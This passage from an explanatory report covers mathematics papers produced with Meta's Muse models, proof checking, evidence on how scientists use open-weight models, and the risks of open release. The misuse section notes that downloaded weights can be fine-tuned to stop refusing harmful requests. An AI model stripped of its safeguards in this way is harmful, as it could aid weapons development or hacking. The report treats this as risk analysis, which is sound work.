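The second property concerns the ways of writing a group's elements as matrices. In a monomial group, for each of the basic ways, one can choose coordinates so that every matrix has exactly one non-zero entry in each row and column. The square's group has this property too. A quarter turn, for instance, has the matrix:

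[ 0 −1 ]
[ 1  0 ]

Brennan and Golich disprove the conjecture in their paper by giving a semiabelian group that isn't monomial. Andres Barei and John Portin reviewed the paper.

Another paper in Meta's collection appears to concern *evolution algebras*, which come partly from genetics. *Idempotent-free non-solvable evolution algebras over ℂ* (Hu and Wen, September 2026) gives a three-dimensional counterexample, the smallest possible, to what is probably the conjecture that paper addresses. Counterexamples of this kind can be easy to check.

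An evolution algebra has basis elements e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on, and the product of any two different ones is zero. The conjecture says that an algebra of this kind over the complex numbers is *solvable* exactly when it contains no element x, apart from zero, with x² = x. Solvable means that if one takes all products of its elements, then all products of those, and so on, only zero is eventually left. The following algebra breaks the rule:

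e₁² = e₁ + e₂
e₂² = −e₁ − e₂
e₃² = 3e₁ + e₂ + 2e₃

For x = x₁e₁ + x₂e₂ + x₃e₃, the condition x² = x becomes:

x₁ = x₁² − x₂² + 3x₃²
x₂ = x₁² − x₂² + x₃²
x₃ = 2x₃²

The last line allows only x₃ = 0 or x₃ = ½. If x₃ = 0, the first two lines make x₁ and x₂ equal, so both are zero. If x₃ = ½, subtracting the second line from the first gives x₁ − x₂ = ½. Adding the two lines gives x₁ + x₂ = x₁ + x₂ + 1, which is impossible. The only solution is therefore zero.

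The algebra still isn't solvable. Its products span the same plane as f = e₁ + e₂ and h = 3e₁ + e₂ + 2e₃. Within that plane, f² = 0, fh = 2f and h² = 8f + 4h. These span the plane again, so repeatedly taking products never reduces it to zero.

A reader can check this example in a few minutes with school algebra, regardless of where it came from. The ellipsoid theorem is much harder to check because its proof has to cover every ellipsoid in every sufficiently large dimension.

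### Human review and computer checking

A benchmark measures how often a model succeeds on a sample of problems with known answers. Meta says its models reached gold-medal level in five high-school Olympiad competitions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. That is evidence of the models' ability, but it doesn't establish whether the ellipsoid conjecture is true. A correct proof would settle that question, even if the model produced many wrong arguments first.

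Numerical experiments have a similar limit. They first led researchers to the figure of d²/4, and Koehler and Sohn ran more of them in 40 dimensions, with eight trials for each distribution. These experiments can't rule out a different pattern in much higher dimensions, but the proofs do.

A proof provides less information about the model than a benchmark does. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes AI's contributions to research mathematics as an "existence proof" that such systems can do important work, but notes that results differ in significance. Calculating a success rate from six finished papers would also require knowing how many problems the mathematicians tried and abandoned.

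Human reviewers read a proof for its logic and usually accept routine steps without writing them out. They can also judge whether the theorem is interesting and whether the paper gives earlier work enough credit. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* calls evaluating mathematical papers labour-intensive and error-prone "even for humans", so Epoch built its benchmark from unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check.

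AI may make the reviewers' work harder. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) cites mathematicians who find AI proofs hard to interpret and too focused on trivial details. In the study, AI and human proofs were also more likely to differ on propositions with more complex proofs, where reviewers most need a familiar structure.

To check a proof by computer, someone translates the theorem, the definitions and every step into a formal language such as Lean. A small program then accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules. The translation can take a lot of work, because the check also requires formal versions of any earlier theorems that the proof uses.

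People still have to check that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. If someone formalised the ellipsoid theorem for one value of d instead of all large values, Lean could accept the proof, but it would prove a much weaker theorem.

Meta's rules require human review and don't mention a computer check. No computer-checked version of any of the six papers is known, so confidence in them depends on the human reviewers and, for the ellipsoid threshold, on the three other proofs. By contrast, the survey *Evolution algebras* (2026) used Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, to verify several of its new observations in the proof checker Lean.

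Mathematicians can also ask another AI to check a proof. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026) presents a proof that its author developed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The author repeatedly tested proposed shortcuts and had AI systems audit the argument, but treated their agreement only as evidence for further checking. The author calls the paper a preliminary report because these audits can't replace a full human one. Two language models may well overlook the same missing step, whereas Lean would reject the proof.

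### Whether the models were open

Neither Muse Spark 1.1 nor 1.2 was open-weight when the mathematicians used it. Muse Spark Open, the downloadable version of 1.2, came out 13 days after the papers. There is no sign that Meta has released the weights of version 1.1.

Mathematicians can now download a model closely related to one of those used for these papers. It may respond differently to the same questions because Meta gave it extra safety training and it runs without the meta.ai chat service. The difference matters little for the theorems, which readers can check without any model, but anyone who wants to measure how much Muse Spark contributed would have to repeat the work with the same version and settings.

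The papers are also weak evidence for the benefits of open weights. The mathematicians used the model through a website that Meta controls, as they could have used a closed model from another company. They did not need to fine-tune the model or keep patient records on their own computers.

Meta published the six papers in the same month as the summit in Menlo Park, but there is no record of anyone presenting them or any other mathematical result there.

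### Larger results from closed models

OpenAI and Anthropic announced more famous results in the same period, using models that outsiders can't download. In August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results that solve, or make substantial progress on, long-standing open problems. An internal version of OpenAI's Astra model found them. The tokens cost roughly $2,000 in total, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which then formalised the arguments.

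In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speed. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs a flow that starts at rest and, under a smooth outside force, develops infinite speed in finite time, although its total kinetic energy stays bounded. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that 10,000 AI agents found the solution under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that a computer has checked the proof and that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit.

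In November, Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blow-up without an outside force. Terence Tao (2026) describes it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* and notes that a computer can check a version of it. Kakaes also reports that a large language model found a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere. Mathematicians had long sought such a structure, which is a way of describing the sphere with complex-number coordinates.

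These problems are far better known than the ones in Meta's papers, and several of the results were checked by computer, which gives stronger assurance than review by a project's own team. These differences don't directly measure the models, because OpenAI ran thousands of agents on a single problem, while Meta's mathematicians exchanged messages with a chatbot. A fair comparison would give Muse Spark Open and a closed model the same unsolved problems, computing budget and amount of human help.

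## What open release does for research: usage, replication and objections

In November Meta wrote that open science is "critical to advancing medical research". After the Austin summit, Chan made the broader claim that open AI helps "to accelerate scientific discovery". Surveys of published papers show that researchers use open models heavily and often adapt them. It is much harder to tell whether this speeds up their discoveries.

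### Downloads, citations and derived models

The number of Llama downloads is uncertain. Lauter counted a billion in 2025, but UC Today puts Hugging Face downloads at 476 million in February 2026, when Alibaba's Qwen models overtook Llama with 942 million. Meta's total probably includes other download sites or modified versions.

Muse Glimmer had 1.25 million downloads less than four months after its release, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the autumn survey of open AI that Hugging Face (2026) published on 30 November. That is a respectable number, but downloads are a rough measure of use. A computing cluster that fetches a fresh copy for every job can add thousands, while a university that stores one copy for 500 people adds one.

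Small models also get most of the downloads. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's summer survey, reports that models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads and those with over 100 billion for 1%. Most models on the site (85.6%) have had fewer than 200 downloads.

凤凰网 reports that users added 14,800 scientific models to Hugging Face between 1 January and 20 November 2026, compared with about 6,200 in the same period of 2025. Scientific datasets rose from 4,200 to 18,400. But AI agents created about one in seven of all new repositories on the site in September, so part of the growth may be automated.

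Citation counts are also misleading, because many papers cite a model without using it. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, found that counting citations overstated the use of foundation models by 160% over five years. At that rate, if 2,600 papers cited a model, about 1,000 of them would have used it.

Derived models are better evidence because producing them takes further work. Bo Wang's group built MedSAM on Segment Anything, and several teams trained rivals to UMA on Meta's OMol25 calculations. None of these groups could have done this with only a chat service.

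### What researchers do with the weights

Trišović and colleagues, most of them at MIT, studied 522,248 papers that cited at least one of 1,629 foundation models. They used a language model to classify the sentences around each citation by whether the citing researchers had used the foundation model, customised it or only mentioned it. They then corrected the totals for classification errors.

Open models made up 78% of the models that scientists had adopted since 2019. Researchers customised the model in 40% of open-model adoptions and 18% of closed-model adoptions. This fits the claim that access to weights lets specialists adapt a model, but the two groups also differ in other ways. Vision models account for 62% of scientific use, and scientists have long fine-tuned small vision models for their own images. Many of the closed models are large language models that can do a new task from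 written instructions.

The use of closed models grew by 423% a year from 2020 to 2023, compared with 24% for open models. Over those three years, the use of closed models increased 143-fold from a very small base, while the use of open models nearly doubled.

In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) looked only at language models and found the opposite trend in more recent papers. Dunivin searched 21 million full texts for model names, then used trained classifiers to separate models that researchers had used from those they merely discussed. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Papers that used only one family of models are the most informative, since a team comparing many models will usually include some open ones.

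| Share of single-family papers | Earlier | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (mostly closed) | 80.9% (2023) | 44.2% |
| Llama | 12.0% (2025) | 8.6% |
| Qwen | – | 22.0% |
| All open-weight families | – | 44.0% |

Open models have therefore become much more common in this research, while Llama has declined. Researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open model, after Dunivin adjusted for other differences. If a comparable researcher elsewhere had a 40% chance of choosing one, a researcher at a Chinese institution would have about a 60% chance. Chinese institutions accounted for 44% of the growth in open-weight use but only about a quarter of the 2026 papers. Dunivin concludes that the growth is not a general turn toward open science. Many researchers seem to choose Qwen because it is good, cheap or familiar, rather than because it is open.

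Neither study can show that open weights speed up research, because laboratories that choose open models may differ from those that don't. Trişović and colleagues found that papers using a model ten times larger had 1.2 times as many citations, but richer laboratories can afford larger models and may get more citations anyway. Research on open-access papers offers little help. *An analysis of the effects of open science indicators on citations* (2025) found 8.6% more citations for open-access papers in France, but a breakdown by field showed a positive link only in medicine and biology.

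A better test would compare similar research topics that gained access at different times. The economist Heidi Williams did this for the human genome in 2013. Genes that the company Celera sequenced first, and temporarily kept under its own terms, attracted roughly 20–30% less later research and product development than genes that were public from the start. This is good evidence that open scientific data can matter, although a model, unlike a gene sequence, can be replaced by other tools. Economists could run a similar test on OMol25 by comparing research on chemistry it covers well with research on chemistry it leaves out, before and after May 2025.

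### Privacy, cost and adaptation

The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists privacy, control, cost, and the ability to inspect and modify a model among the reasons for choosing open AI. The privacy benefit needs little statistical evidence, because a hospital that runs a model itself doesn't have to send its reports to a vendor. The hospital still has to secure its computers and should be careful about publishing a model fine-tuned on patient records, because models can memorise parts of their training text.

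The evidence on cost is good for some tasks. 凤凰网 gives results from DeepSWE, a software engineering test that ran every model in the same agent program. The open model GLM-5.3 solved 69% of the tasks at an average cost of $3.99 per attempt, while Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41. Dividing by the success rates gives the cost of each solved task:

GLM-5.3: $3.99 ÷ 0.69 ≈ $5.78
Claude Fable 5: $13.41 ÷ 0.70 ≈ $19.16

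Scientists write a lot of software, so this saving is relevant to them. The saving would shrink or disappear on tasks where the cheaper model fails much more often, especially if a researcher has to find the failures.

Adaptation has the clearest evidence in Meta's own fields. In the Columbia tests on cell images, DINOv3 performed much better after further training. A laboratory could not have done this training through an online service that returned only the model's features. Some closed vendors offer fine-tuning, but they usually keep the resulting weights.

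### Repeating a result, with and without the training data

Suppose a team uses a language model to classify 10,000 radiology reports and publishes the result. Another team that wants to repeat the work needs the same reports, instructions and model. The first team can archive the weights of an open model, but the vendor of a closed model may have changed or withdrawn it by the time the second team needs it.

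*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) therefore advises researchers to use an open-weight model whenever possible and to justify any closed one. It advises reviewers to treat failure to address these problems as grounds for rejection. That seems too strict for a proof, which readers can check without the model, but reasonable for a study whose result depends on the model's judgements.

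Weights alone don't guarantee an identical result, so the team also has to record the model's exact version, any compression, the full instructions and the settings for random choices. A rented copy of an open model is less reliable for replication because the hosting company might compress it differently.

Without the training data, outsiders cannot rebuild a model or check whether it was trained on the test questions. They can check this for UMA, as with the Transition1x reactions, because the contents of OMol25 are published, but nobody outside Meta can do so for Muse Spark Open.

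Open-weight models normally come without full information about their training data. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), an analysis of 16 notable releases found none that supplied the training data information the Open Source Initiative requires. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) names several less famous models that come with their data and code, including OLMo from the research institute Ai2 and Pythia from EleutherAI. A scientist studying how training data affects a model's answers would do better to use one of these than Muse.

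Llama 4 shows the risk of relying on a developer's own scores. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its benchmark results, and that the public version did not perform as well. With open weights, researchers could test the public version independently, but they could not reproduce the original scores.

Even complete data can take too much computing to reproduce. OMol25 took 6.6 billion core-hours, so a university cluster with 10,000 cores would need about 75 years to repeat it. Chemists can still check a sample. At the average of 47 core-hours each, 100 calculations would take that cluster about half an hour.

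### How far behind open models are

The best open language models trail the best closed ones by a few months on general tests, though the size of the gap depends on the test.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, as reported by 凤凰网 | Leading open models and closed models with similar scores | 2–5 months |
| Epoch AI | Average on a combined index since January 2026 | 4 months |
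| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Visual and spatial reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) provides an independent check from 3 December. He took each leading open model's score and looked back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. By that measure, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the leading US open model, was 177 days behind. Closed laboratories may have reached those scores earlier with unreleased models, so the true technical lag could be longer.

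Ergo's lead also means that Meta's claim about Muse Spark Open no longer holds. In October, Alexandr Wang called Muse Spark Open the most capable US open-weight model to date, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026). Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December, less than seven weeks later.

Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by 4–6 months on those with public questions and 8–10 months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that questions and answers from public tests end up in training data. The comparison used only about 110 scores, and its figures are older than Raschka's, so the difference between public and private tests is more useful than the exact number of months.

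### Where the gap matters in science

The gap is much larger when an AI agent has to carry out a long research task. Terminal-Bench-Science consists of 70 tasks that scientists drew from their own work, such as fitting models to data, reconstructing images and running simulations. A program checks the files the agent produces. The organisers chose the tasks from 920 proposals and rejected those that leading models could already solve easily.

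In the first results, from August, the best closed model, Claude Opus 5, solved 30% of the tasks and the best open one, GLM 5.3, solved 8.1%. 凤凰网 reports later scores of 63% for GPT-6 Astra and 13% for the open DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with most open models below 10%. If the tasks were the same, open models in November still scored far below Claude Opus 5's August result. The original tasks included only two in chemistry and four each in neuroscience and materials science, too few to measure the gap in any one of these fields.

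A laboratory that wants an agent to plan and run an analysis therefore has good reason to use a closed model, if its data rules allow it. The same applies to mathematicians working on a famous open problem.

The gap hardly matters for much other work. A hospital sorting radiology reports needs a model that is accurate on its own reports, and a small fine-tuned model may be enough. In materials science, the foundation models researchers used were on average 5.8 years old when the research was published, according to Trišović and colleagues, so few of these researchers were waiting for the latest release.

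A general ranking is also of little use for judging UMA, DINOv3, SAM 3 or TRIBE v2. A chatbot cannot replace UMA in a simulation of atoms, for example. These models compete mainly with other specialised models, many of them open.

### Misuse of weights that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model as a service can block dangerous requests, close an abuser's account and correct the model when someone finds a flaw. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for the copies people have downloaded. Users can also fine-tune their copies to stop refusing harmful requests. Critics worry most that such a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems.

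Supporters of open release reply that the same help is often available elsewhere. Kimi K3.1 Pro is already public, so withholding a weaker American model would do little to stop a determined attacker. This is a fair point about Muse Spark Open, but every developer except the leader could make it, and it doesn't help decide when the leader should stop releasing models openly.

Another reply is that open models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders time to use the best closed models first. But Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open models were only four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Software companies can fix many flaws in that time, but hospitals often take longer to update their equipment, and defences against a new disease can take years.

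These risks vary greatly among Meta's models:

| Model | Main concern | If Meta releases no successor |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open | Help with weapons or hacking once someone removes its safety training | Other large open models can replace it |
| Muse Glimmer | The same, though a much smaller model is likely to be less capable | Easy to replace |
| UMA | Screening for toxic compounds | Others can train on the published data |
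| DINOv3 and SAM 3 | Surveillance and finding military targets | Users can keep adapting the current models |
| TRIBE v2 | Designing media or advertising to provoke particular brain responses | Others can build on the code and on brain recordings from many groups |

The concerns in the table are possibilities, not reported cases. The concern about UMA is fairly remote because the model predicts energies and forces, not whether a compound is poisonous or how to make it. Licences that prohibit military use may deter companies and universities, but they won't stop someone who intends to commit a crime.

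### The safety tests Meta published

Meta tests its Muse models under a policy called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of human control over AI. The safety report on the original Muse Spark also describes how Meta protects the model's weights from theft, which is pointless once a company publishes them.

In June, Meta (2026) reported that a version called Muse Spark Contemplating was among the best at refusing requests related to dangerous work in chemistry and biology. But in its July evaluation report on Muse Spark 1.1, Meta (2026) could not rule out that the model, when tested without safeguards, reached the company's "high risk" threshold in both cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Meta judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower" with several layers of safeguards, and released the model.

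All three were closed models running on Meta's servers. Muse Spark Open comes from the later version 1.2. If that version is at least as capable, the July result without safeguards is more relevant to the downloadable model. Meta's extra safety training will stop casual misuse, but refusal scores don't measure how well that training withstands deliberate removal. To measure that, testers would have to fine-tune the model to comply with harmful requests and then see how much useful help it gave.

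Meta ran version 1.2 as a service before releasing Muse Spark Open, so unlike a company that publishes weights on the first day, it had a chance to look for misuse while it could still change or withdraw the model. That order makes sense for future releases too.

### Dependence on Meta

*Life After Llama* reported that the closed launch of Muse Spark worried developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama. They could keep using their copies, but these would gradually fall behind newer models, and switching takes work. For example, a hospital that had fine-tuned and tested Llama on its own reports would have to repeat both steps with Qwen or Muse.

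The specialised models create a different kind of dependence, on Meta for new data. Several groups could train a successor to UMA on OMol25, but few could pay for another dataset of that size. If Meta lost interest in chemistry, the current data would remain useful, but the supply of new data might slow.

A laboratory that hopes for another grant from Meta also has a financial reason to choose Meta's model, even when a competitor's is better. Universities could reduce this pressure by testing at least one model from another developer and publishing the comparison.

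### Other ways to give scientists access

Governments can pay for computers instead of relying on companies for models. UC Today reports that Canada has committed $890 million to a national AI supercomputer and that the EU has mobilised €200 billion for AI infrastructure. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation began a pilot that gives researchers shared AI computing. These schemes work well alongside open weights, since few laboratories can run Muse Spark Open on their own machines. SYNAPS-I already combines the two by running DINOv3 and SAM 3 on government computers.

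Closed laboratories can give researchers free or cheaper use of their best models. Anthropic announced a science programme in 2025 that offered up to $20,000 in credits, and OpenAI has offered researchers up to $1,000. At Claude Fable 5's list price of $50 per million output tokens, $20,000 would buy 400 million output tokens, before the cost of input. That is plenty for many studies, and the models are stronger than any open release. But researchers still have to send their data to the company, and they can't archive the model.

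Public institutions can also train their own models. Mozilla describes a Swiss consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Such a consortium will struggle to match the spending of Meta or Alibaba, so its models are unlikely to lead general rankings. But its release is more useful than Muse Spark Open for research on how training data shapes a model's behaviour, because other scientists can change the data, retrain the model and compare the results.
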